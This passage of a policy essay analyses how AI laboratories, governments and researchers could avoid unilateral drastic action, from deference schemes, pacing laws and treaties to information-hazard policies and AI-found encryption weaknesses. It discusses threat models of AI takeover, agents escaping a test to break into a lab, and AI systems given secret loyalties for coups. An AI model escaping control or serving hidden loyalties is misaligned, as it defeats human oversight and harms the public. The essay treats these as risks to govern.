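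If the government doesn't reply, the laboratory should still be banned from acting against others. Supporters of pivotal acts will object that a slow government could then let everyone die, and governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. But an exception for slow replies would let the laboratory decide for itself how long to wait.

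A laboratory can promise in advance to obey government orders to stop, which gives the government a veto. The promise should not oblige the laboratory to do whatever officials ask, because an order to use its AI against somebody would give the government a weapon. The laboratory can keep the right to refuse such an order or challenge it in court.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A government that wanted to rely on a company's promise to let governments decide would have to write it into a licence or a law.

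### Why a government might decide better

A laboratory sees only part of what a rival is doing. An intelligence agency might know that the rival has postponed its project, or that a foreign government already plans to stop it. Learning this should make the laboratory less confident about acting, and so should a refusal from a government that has such information. A government can also combine warnings from several laboratories that would never share their secrets with each other.

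Officials need these warnings because much of the danger now arises inside companies. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the AI systems behind the cyberattacks of summer 2026 had not been released. The attacks happened during research and testing, so rules about released products would have come too late.

A government can enforce its decision against a domestic rival without sabotage, for example through a court order or an inspection. Voters can remove the people who made the decision, and the rival can appeal. A government that disables a data centre in another country lacks this legitimacy, because the people there did not elect it.

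### The same problem among states

Bostrom and colleagues noted in 2016 that deferring to national law only moves the unilateralist situation up to the level of states. The original model shows how much that move could still achieve. Suppose ten laboratories in five countries are considering an action worth −1.

| Who decides | Harmful action happens |
|---|---|
| Ten laboratories, each for itself | 82% |
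| Five governments, each judging as well as one laboratory | 58% |
| Five governments, each following the majority of five independent advisers | 15% |
| Two governments, each following the majority of five independent advisers | 6% |

Most of the improvement comes from better decisions within each government, and little comes from the decision-maker being a government, so a president who listens to one adviser is no safer than a chief executive. The last row assumes that only two governments could carry out the action, which may be roughly true of the most ambitious steps in AI but not of sabotage. It also assumes that both want what is best for everyone, which is doubtful for states.

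### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published an outline for American legislation on 30 November. The most detailed summary is in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, and it agrees in substance with the news report by Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. The law would contain five elements:

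1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not only before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
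4. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds, and would block the training or use of models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety and security.

Together these would cover much of what a laboratory would promise under a deferral scheme. Officials would learn about dangerous models early and could say no. The principles would restrain an attack on a rival only indirectly, by letting officials block the internal use of a model capable of it. A law could close this gap by also requiring companies to report threats from others and forbidding them to respond by force.

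The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It has more effect when progress is faster, which is when a slowdown seems most useful. If a company trained a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep the newest one out of research for half of that time. If AI cut the interval to one month, research would always rely on a model about three generations old.

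Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI still thinks the periods are too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Anthropic's own practice suggests that even this much restraint is hard for a company to accept alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require with the 14 days his company has adopted.

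The value of the power to block depends on the quality of the tests behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology objected to an earlier federal framework because its main requirements relied on methods that did not exist yet, including measures of recursive self-improvement and loss of control. The framework also lacked a supply of certified assessors. Amodei's outline would need both the methods and the assessors. Zvi supports the outline but asks what would make the tests effective.

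### Fixed rules and expert judgment

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier* soon after the laboratory employees' letter in July. *How to pace the US frontier* gives four options for American regulation, starting with a temporary pause, which the government could impose by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models.

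A longer-lasting version would require the company to devote about 70% to customers and 25% to safety research, and to publish the results of that research. The remaining 5% could go to making models more capable. The publication requirement would replace checks by officials, who would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company has little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research if its competitors can read the results.

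Another option resembles Amodei's waiting period but is much stricter. Companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it to help with AI research. Auditors would need to see what the models were doing and might have to make exceptions for safety work.

The last option would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would require every company to stay below a threshold. AI Futures Project gives the example of roughly 1% per month. Three companies that each ran this risk would have a combined 40% chance of causing a takeover within about 17 months. The group admits this is enormously high, and chose the figure because it thinks the United States might not be able to do much better alone while staying ahead of China.

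A well-run limit on risk would target the danger more precisely than a limit on computing power. It would reward a company for removing a misbehaving model, which a fixed computing quota does not. But a risk limit relies on judgments that nobody can check against a record of past catastrophes. AI Futures Project also warns that a malicious government could declare a disfavoured company too risky, and nobody could prove bias. A computing quota applies to everyone equally, and officials who ignored one company's violation would be easier to catch.

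By late November one of the group's own researchers had become more sceptical of relying on judgment. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises schemes in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure would tend to give dangerous models official approval. His objection also applies to parts of Amodei's outline, though thresholds the agency set in advance would leave less room for argument.

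Simple rules seem the better place to start when deciding about drastic steps. They are cruder, but a laboratory that fears its rival can see whether the rival is obeying them.

### What the law allowed in December 2026

At the start of December, the United States had no federal law that let officials block the training of a model on safety grounds. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that no country had a law specifically about superintelligence. Britain's AI minister claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the data centres and its copyright law made training such a model illegal. Neither the lack of data centres nor the copyright law would help officials judge a warning from a laboratory.

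| Law or agreement | What officials learn | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California and, from January 2027, New York | Serious incidents and companies' safety plans | Nothing directly, but they can seek fines |
| The European Union's AI Act | Test results and serious incidents | The sale of a dangerous model in Europe |
| American export controls | Little about safety | Access to some models |
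| The White House accord | What companies choose to share | Nothing |
| The US–China incident channel | What the other government chooses to share | Nothing |

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no law suited to blocking an AI model, so it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent and accountable than a statute. A laboratory that had promised to obey the government that June would in effect have promised to follow whatever terms it negotiated privately with a few officials.

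Congress has several bills to choose from. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) described one in July that would make companies report incidents and create a formal procedure for responding to them, from slowing a system down to shutting it off completely. Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, who supports the bill, found it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to resort to an export law. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until Congress passes broader rules.

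The November elections improved the chances of a law, but one is still unlikely. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, which seems achievable. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

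### Washington and Beijing

After Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. China's statement called the dialogue an AI dialogue. The governments planned another exchange by November, but by early December they had apparently not announced any limit on training or any way to inspect each other.

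A channel for reporting incidents is still useful. Without one, if an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. But a government can choose not to send a warning, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, for the same reasons that apply to other people's restraint.

Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his second essay. In the same essay, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he asked Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese access to data centres outside China. He argues that a larger lead would give American companies time to be careful. A larger lead might do that, but a Chinese official could also conclude that the Americans are offering talks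 to stay ahead. Hot Air notes that the state-run Global Times had already called his September essay a "Cold War playbook".

MIRI's draft treaty goes much further than a dialogue. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 advanced ones would have to register them and accept inspection. The parties would also restrict research that could make AI much more powerful with fewer chips, because it would make the limits useless.

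If both countries kept to it, the treaty would solve the main problem with national law, because neither government could go ahead on its own estimate. The difficulty is enforcing it against a state that breaks the rules or never joins. The draft allows a party to take "protective actions", which can include cyberattacks and military strikes, if there is credible evidence that somebody is about to build superintelligence. These actions are supposed to be a last resort, normally after sanctions and other pressure.

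But a single party can decide that the evidence is credible, so the treaty would recreate a unilateralist situation at the point where a mistake could start a war. The drafters allow this because a council might still be debating when the system was finished. As a compromise, the treaty could let any party demand an emergency inspection but require several parties to agree before anyone used force.

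### Sabotage as deterrence

Without a treaty, states may rely on threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that they already do, and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their account, if one state seems close to dominating the others with AI, the others will spy on its project, then covertly corrupt its training runs, and if necessary attack its power plants or bomb its data centres. This threat should deter any state from trying to get that far ahead.

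Hendrycks and his co-authors want to make this arrangement safer by having states agree on a ladder of escalation, build data centres away from cities and let each other see more of their projects. That would be better than secret plans for sabotage, but each attack would still be a unilateral safety action by a state.

The arrangement gives every capable state a veto over everyone else's AI. Suppose a project's true value is +1, four states could sabotage it, and each has a 16% chance of judging it harmful. The chance that at least one attacks is 50%. Deterrence also has to work for years. If each of the four states had a 5% chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a threatening one, the chance of at least one unnecessary attack would be 19% in the first year and 64% over five years. These figures are illustrative. Fear of retaliation would make states more careful, but it would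 also make them hesitate to attack a project that was dangerous.

Critics doubt that states could monitor AI development well enough for the threats to work. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies who count chips and data centres could miss a sudden advance in algorithms or see a danger where there was none. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity and that the alternatives are worse.

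The argument that states can deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage is more convincing as a warning of what states might do than as a check on unilateral action. Nuclear deterrence did survive a good deal of ambiguity, but a nuclear power could wait until somebody had attacked it. A state that wants to prevent superintelligence has to strike first, based on a forecast, and informed people make very different forecasts about AI. Sabotage also only delays a project, since the victim can rebuild somewhere better hidden.

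### An executive who wants power

A government that can stop dangerous AI may itself become a threat. Seizing a state has traditionally required soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, and coups often fail because too many of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by replacing them.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could openly deploy military and administrative AI that obeys him rather than the law. Someone who helped build the systems could give them secret loyalties, so that they appeared to serve the state until they were needed. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into the computer systems of anyone likely to resist.

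Deferring to the government could help with the last of these. Laboratories would send their most alarming discoveries to a few officials, perhaps in secret, and those officials could forbid everyone else to build comparable systems. A president could use a real emergency as an excuse to block all the leading models while keeping one of them running for his own staff.

Leaving the decision with the laboratories doesn't avoid the risk of a coup, because Davidson and his colleagues think a laboratory's leaders could attempt one too. A chief executive who carried out a pivotal act would already have disabled everyone else's AI. Critch's view that AI developers shouldn't hold the power to shut down runaway AI therefore needs to be paired with a rule for governments.

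Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers and governments train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also recommend that independent auditors check these systems for secret loyalties. Armed forces should buy AI from more than one company, and several institutions should have access to the most powerful systems, so that no single office can use them unobserved.

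These precautions are sensible, but auditors cannot yet reliably find a well-hidden loyalty. Spreading access also makes it harder to prevent unilateral action. If three offices could each order an attack worth −1 on a foreign project, the chance that at least one would do so is 40%. If two of the three had to agree, the chance would be 7%. It is safer to let several offices monitor an AI system and stop it, but require more than one of them to agree before anybody uses it against others.

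The same precaution should shape any power to block training. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold that power. Amodei does want officials to follow a defined administrative process, but most of the protection would have to come from that process. The agency should have to publish its thresholds, apply them to every company and to the government's own projects, give written reasons and defend them quickly in court. An emergency order should expire unless Congress renews it. Most importantly, the power to stop a model should not include the power to take it over.

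### Incumbents who write the rules

David Sacks and others have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Hot Air claims that Amodei wants the government to impose a system run by people with ties to his company. Le Pogam argues that leading laboratories can afford large legal teams, so strict rules would keep newcomers out.

Critics' most specific complaint is that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, when the leading models use about 10^27 and the laws in California and New York start at 10^26. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

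But in June Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that met this threshold and also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The second condition would exempt almost every start-up, so the draft law's effect on competition depends on whether it kept that condition. Critics who mention only the first threshold leave this out.

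Amodei acknowledged in September that his support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture. His second essay has some good answers, including support for two policies that a company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would not normally ask for. Zvi quotes him as saying that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, and that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

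Anthropic's lobbying is harder to defend. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says the only federal bill it has supported was an industry draft in October, which Common Dreams describes as overriding some state laws and letting the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. This is nearly the opposite of what the essay proposes. Bullock suggests a fair test, in which somebody writes the bill that Amodei describes and sees whether Anthropic supports it.

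His criticism also shows that capture can produce rules so demanding that only the largest companies can meet them, or so weak that they merely approve what those companies already do. Exempting small developers helps only with the first problem. To address the second, the legislature needs to know whether the auditors have become too close to the companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the auditors' independence.

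Regulatory capture would be a serious problem for a laboratory that had promised to defer to government. If officials took their advice mainly from its largest competitor, they probably wouldn't act on the laboratory's warning about that competitor. The competitor might also persuade them that the laboratory was the threat. The promise should therefore name at least one office that neither regulates the industry nor recruits from it.

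### States that play for time

A state can also join talks in order to catch up. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. If the United States paused development during nine months of negotiation and China did not, most of that lead would be gone before anyone signed an agreement. The lead may be even smaller, since Hot Air cites one index on which a Chinese model released in November scores only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra.

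The United States could use the same tactic, proposing talks while its companies trained the next generation of models. Each side would then see the other's progress as proof of bad faith.

Going slower may not set the Americans back as much as these figures suggest. AI Futures Project points out that China makes much of its progress by learning from American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. If American companies slowed down and spent the time on security, others would have less to copy or steal, and the American lead might even grow.

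Both governments could limit the risk by trading small steps instead of waiting for a complete treaty. Each could freeze its largest training runs for a month, let inspectors look at an agreed set of data centres, and renew the freeze only if the inspectors were satisfied. A side that was stalling would gain a month at most. As with a pause among companies, neither side should be the sole judge of whether the other has cheated.

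## Restricting dangerous information

Votes, reviews and joint commitments all require people to tell others what they know. Sometimes the knowledge is dangerous, as with a way to remove a model's safeguards or a technique that would let any laboratory train a much more powerful system. In these cases publishing is the drastic step, and even asking for advice spreads the information.

### Why one publisher is enough

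Publication closely fits the model of the unilateralist's curse because anyone who knows a secret can post it online for free, and the effect is the same whoever posts it. If twenty people know of a finding whose publication would be worth −1, there is a 97% chance, under the earlier assumptions, that at least one of them will publish it.

Nobody can recall dangerous information once it is published, because readers keep copies and remember what they read. A decision to withhold it is easier to reverse, since someone who waits a month can still publish. That is a good reason to wait when in doubt, though waiting can harm people who need the information to protect themselves.

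Secrets also become harder to keep over time. If ten people know a secret and each has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, the chance that it gets out within ten years is 63%. Somebody else may make the same discovery. Secrecy therefore usually delays disclosure, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime.

### What counts as an information hazard

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*. He used it for the risk that comes from spreading harmful true information, but people now often use it for the information itself.

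The danger can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or in a general idea, such as Rotblat's thought that an atomic bomb might be possible. Bostrom also described attention hazards, which arise when somebody points to information that is already public and so tells malicious people where to look. An editor can cut the data from a paper, but the paper would still convey the idea and draw attention to the public information.

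"Infohazard", short for "information hazard", causes confusion because people also use it for information that harms whoever hears it. Someone may not want to know that he carries the gene for an incurable disease, so a doctor can protect him by asking before telling him. Asking first doesn't help with instructions for making a virus, because the person most eager to hear them may be the one who would use them to harm others. Some AI safety researchers use "exfohazard" for information that is safe for any one person to know but dangerous once widely known. The AI safety community's rules deal mainly with exfohazards.

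Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but whoever applies it has to judge what is true. If a secret method doesn't work, hiding it protects nobody and stops outsiders from finding the mistake.

### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private, a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Results stayed inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained that work on making AI safe might also show others how to make it more powerful. He also believed researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each new idea was safe to publish.

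In December 2020 MIRI reported that the main research programme behind the policy had largely failed. Some of its staff had meanwhile continued to publish other work. By 2024 the institute had turned mainly to policy work and public communication, which is difficult to do in secret.

No dangerous method is known to have leaked from MIRI, but outsiders can't tell whether it had any to protect. They also can't study why the programme failed, so other researchers may spend years on the same ideas. Secrecy also caused problems inside the institute. Jessica Taylor, who left MIRI in 2017 as the secret projects were beginning, wrote in 2021 that she and her colleagues had been told not to ask each other what they were working on. She also recalled being discouraged from writing a blog post on when advanced AI might arrive, because an honest discussion might make it arrive sooner. Many people have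 published such forecasts since. This is one former employee's account, but it shows how restrictions meant for technical methods can end up limiting ordinary debate.

### The student who held back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company released only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own copy of the full model with computing time that Google gave to researchers, and said he would release it on 1 July. He thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger.

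Before that date he talked to staff at OpenAI and to Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at MIRI, and changed his mind. He still didn't expect his copy to do much harm, partly because it performed worse than the original. But he thought somebody would eventually build a dangerous model, and that the field needed habits of caution before then. If outsiders copied and released every model a laboratory held back, laboratories would have little reason to hold anything back.

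On 22 August, about seven weeks after Leahy's planned date, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000 and said they wanted to show how easy it was. OpenAI released the original on 5 November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It had already released a version half the size in August. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the smaller version's text 6.72 out of 10 for credibility and the full model's text 6.91, so withholding the full model had protected people very little.

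Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released a language model larger than GPT-2 in March 2021 and one more than thirteen times GPT-2's size in February 2022. The machine-written spam that OpenAI had feared from GPT-2 did become common later, but with much stronger models.

The case is encouraging in that Leahy announced his plan before carrying it out, listened to people who disagreed, and deferred to them although his estimate of the harm had hardly changed. But his restraint gained a delay of a few weeks at most, because nobody had persuaded the graduates at Brown to wait. His argument about habits is also weaker than it looks, because a false alarm gives people practice in holding back but also a reason to ignore the next warning.

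### Conjecture's three levels

In 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, and adopted much stricter rules. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up AGI development. This includes code that trains models faster and even the fact that Conjecture is interested in someone else's published training technique, since revealing that interest would draw attention to the technique.

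The policy has five main steps:

1. The project leader and a coordinator, who was Leahy himself, decide whether each new project is secret, private or public. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal.
2. For a secret project, the members write down the name of everyone who knows about it, along with any facts that they may share more widely. They may discuss a private project with whole groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation.
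3. A member who wants to let someone else into a secret first asks the project leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settles any dispute, and can veto a newcomer whom everyone else accepts.
4. A secret project becomes private only if every member and the coordinator agree. A private project becomes public only if every member agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve.
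5. Anyone who leaks on purpose loses his job, including senior managers. The company is lenient about honest mistakes, so that people will report them quickly.

Between organisations, the sanction for leaking is mostly damage to the leaker's reputation. Conjecture expected that in a field as small as AI safety, few people would risk being permanently known as a leaker. This is plausible for researchers who want to stay in the field, but the threat does little to deter someone who is leaving for a better-paid job or who can leak anonymously, and it will weaken as the field grows.

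Conjecture justified the access lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. It falls to 21% if each is 95% reliable, and to 4% if each is 90% reliable. Telling fewer people therefore reduces the risk of a leak. The same formula describes the unilateralist's curse, in which the risk is that at least one person is too optimistic about an action and takes it.

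The rules for release produce the opposite error, spoiling, because any member of a secret project, or its coordinator, can block the release of a result that is worth sharing. In a project with four members and a coordinator, at least one of the five would do so 58% of the time, on the earlier figures. Conjecture openly accepted this bias because it thought a leak could be catastrophic and a missed chance to share usually would not be. But it wrote that alignment researchers need to share ideas to be effective, so the bias also harms safety.

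The coordinator has a great deal of power because he knows every secret, decides who may learn one, and judges whether a leak was deliberate. If he is suspected of a leak, the next person in a fixed order judges him, and Conjecture said it might bring in outsiders. The outside vote on publication is a better safeguard, though Conjecture was still recruiting the voters when it announced the policy. The company does not appear to have reported how many projects it released or how many secrets leaked, so the policy is more useful as a model for drafting rules than as evidence that such rules work.

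### A veto for every worrier

Researchers in different organisations have no common coordinator. Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, proposed a norm for them in a 2023 post called *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*. Under this norm, if a colleague shares an idea and warns that it could be dangerous if it spread, the researcher should keep it private, even if it seems obviously wrong or trivial on their own understanding of AI.

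He starts from the fact that alignment researchers hold very different theories of AI risk and don't know whose is right. If each researcher shares whatever seems harmless under their own theory, a dangerous idea stays secret only if everyone who hears it holds a theory under which it is dangerous. This is a deference norm for information, and it applies the argument for the principle of conformity, with the added point that the mistaken people may be in the majority.

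The objection to this norm is that it gives a veto to anyone who thinks an idea is dangerous. If ten researchers each have an independent 16% chance of thinking a harmless idea dangerous, there is an 82% chance that at least one will object to it. The norm also keeps bad theories from being corrected, because someone who thinks the objector is wrong can't publish an explanation of why.

Requiring three objectors instead of one would reduce the share of harmless ideas that the group suppresses from 82% to 20%. If each researcher has an 84% chance of recognising a dangerous idea, at least three would still object to nearly all dangerous ideas. But Ruthenis could reply that the researchers' errors aren't independent. If only one of the ten holds the correct theory, that researcher may be the only one to object to a dangerous idea, and a rule that requires three objections would allow its release.

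His norm therefore makes most sense for ideas that someone has shared in confidence and that could do enormous harm if correct. As a general rule, it would block too much research. An objection could instead delay publication by, say, a month while the objector explains his reasons to someone both sides trust. If he can't convince that person, his colleague would be free to publish.

### Two encryption disclosures in two weeks

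Late in 2026, the leading laboratories had to decide what to do with findings about encryption, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secret. They handled two sets of findings quite differently.

On 16 November Anthropic sent drafts of several papers to independent cryptographers and the American government. Its unreleased models had found a new theoretical attack on two encryption standards that the government had chosen to protect data against future quantum computers. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack is much slower in practice than methods researchers already knew, and even those are far too slow to matter. Anthropic published the papers on 30 November so that other researchers could check them.

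The secret began to come out before then. The Guardian reported on 28 November that laboratories were holding back important findings about encryption. Early the next day, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), in which 21 cryptographers advise on how to disclose such findings. His post had 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Some readers took it as a sign that Anthropic was about to announce a major break, and he had to explain that the group was independent of the company.

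Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, so he could later prove that he had known the title without revealing it at once. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) describes how another user found the title by having AI models guess plausible ones until one matched the hash. By Monday, three reviewers had also talked anonymously to a reporter, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

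These leaks did no serious damage because the attack was useless in practice. If it had worked, even a partial leak could have been disastrous. But on the day of publication, the reviewers also issued CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards because the older systems are easier to break. Anthropic could not have given this advice as credibly by itself. Without it, some companies might have read about the attack and stayed with weaker encryption.

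The second set of findings was more dangerous. On 2 December the NSA, the American codemaking and codebreaking agency, and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and did not name the affected systems. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses were unrelated to the November papers. The companies withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries, restricted access to the findings, and said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

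VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the laboratories and the government had been in private talks since the summer. The government asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took the joint statement as a sign that testing had continued. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

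Two laboratories found such weaknesses independently, which supports her view. This is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, and also that secrecy will not last, because a third group with a similar model could find them too. It therefore matters whether defenders can finish their repairs first. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Smaller organisations will probably take longer.

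The companies seem to have been right to publish the November papers and withhold the later findings, given what an attacker could do with each. It is harder to say whether they consulted enough people about the later findings. Their statement mentions only the American government, although people in every country rely on the same encryption. Wider consultation would have been fairer to those people, but the November papers show how quickly news spreads even among experts a company has chosen.

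### Secrecy against scrutiny

A vote can correct one person's mistake about publication, but each additional voter is another person who might leak. Suppose publishing a finding would be worth −1, and the discoverer agrees to follow the majority of a group that includes him. The other members don't know the finding yet, and each has a fixed chance of keeping it secret. The last two columns of the table show how often the finding gets out, through either a mistaken vote or a leak.

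| Voters, including the discoverer | Majority wrongly approves publication | Gets out if each newcomer is 95% reliable | Gets out if each newcomer is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 16% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 21% | 6.9% |
| 7 | 1.5% | 28% | 7.2% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 34% | 8.4% |

Asking newcomers for advice achieves nothing or makes matters worse if they are 95% reliable, but if they are 99% reliable, a group of five is best and more than halves the risk. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that designers of such a vote should care more about how well the voters keep secrets than about how many there are. The discoverer should start with anyone who already knows the finding, because asking them reveals nothing new.

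There are several ways to get some scrutiny without telling everybody the secret.

| Method | What outsiders get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | A judgment from someone who has seen the evidence | The intermediary may depend on the laboratory |
| Staged disclosure | The whole finding, after a delay | Some dangers have no repair, so no date is safe |
| Announcing that a finding exists | A warning, and perhaps advice | Rumours, and attackers learn that there is something to find |
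| Publishing a hash | Later proof of what the author had written and when | No evidence that it is true |

The CIRG is a promising model for an intermediary because its members have their own reputations and serve independently of their employers. Several have ties to the cryptocurrency industry, which relies on encryption, so they may have a stake in how a finding reaches the public. An intermediary also needs to know about failed attacks, and the group asked laboratories to report which systems they had tried and failed to break and how much effort they had spent. Without these reports, an outsider can't tell whether a system is strong or whether nobody has tried to break it.

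An intermediary could also divide a question so that most reviewers never see the dangerous part. If a laboratory wanted to use a secret method to disable a rival's computers, two technical experts could read the method and report only whether it would work as claimed. A larger panel could then assume that it works and judge the rest of the plan, including the alternatives, the risk of retaliation and who would gain power. Most objections to a pivotal act concern these matters, which the panel can discuss without the technical details.

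Staged disclosure is common in computer security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. The deadline stops companies from using secrecy as an excuse to do nothing, but it assumes that a repair is possible in that time. For a finding about encryption, a 90-day deadline starting in early December would expire in March, while even the laboratories that found the weaknesses were still moving their own systems off the affected encryption. For a finding with no repair, such as a simple recipe for a weapon, a deadline would only postpone the harm. The delay should therefore depend on the progress of the repair, and somebody other than the discoverer should decide when the repair is far enough along to publish.

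Announcing a finding without its details gives defenders an early warning that they can't check. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. That is about the best result such an announcement can have, since people can act on the advice without knowing the details. For many dangers from AI there is no such advice, and competitors mainly learn from the announcement that a search will succeed. Publishing a finding with the details edited out also has limits, as the review of the flu papers showed.

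A hash takes the least effort of these methods. A laboratory could publish a hash of its drastic plan before consulting anyone, and reviewers could later check that the laboratory had not rewritten the plan after hearing their objections. Hoskinson's mistake was to hash a short title that others could guess. A hash of the whole document with a long random number added would have been practically impossible to reverse.

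### Who could exploit secrecy

A laboratory may hide weak evidence by calling it hazardous. For example, it might claim that a rival's model is about to escape human control, but that publishing the proof would teach others how to build the model. Since the laboratory could say this with or without proof, the claim alone should hardly change anyone's mind.

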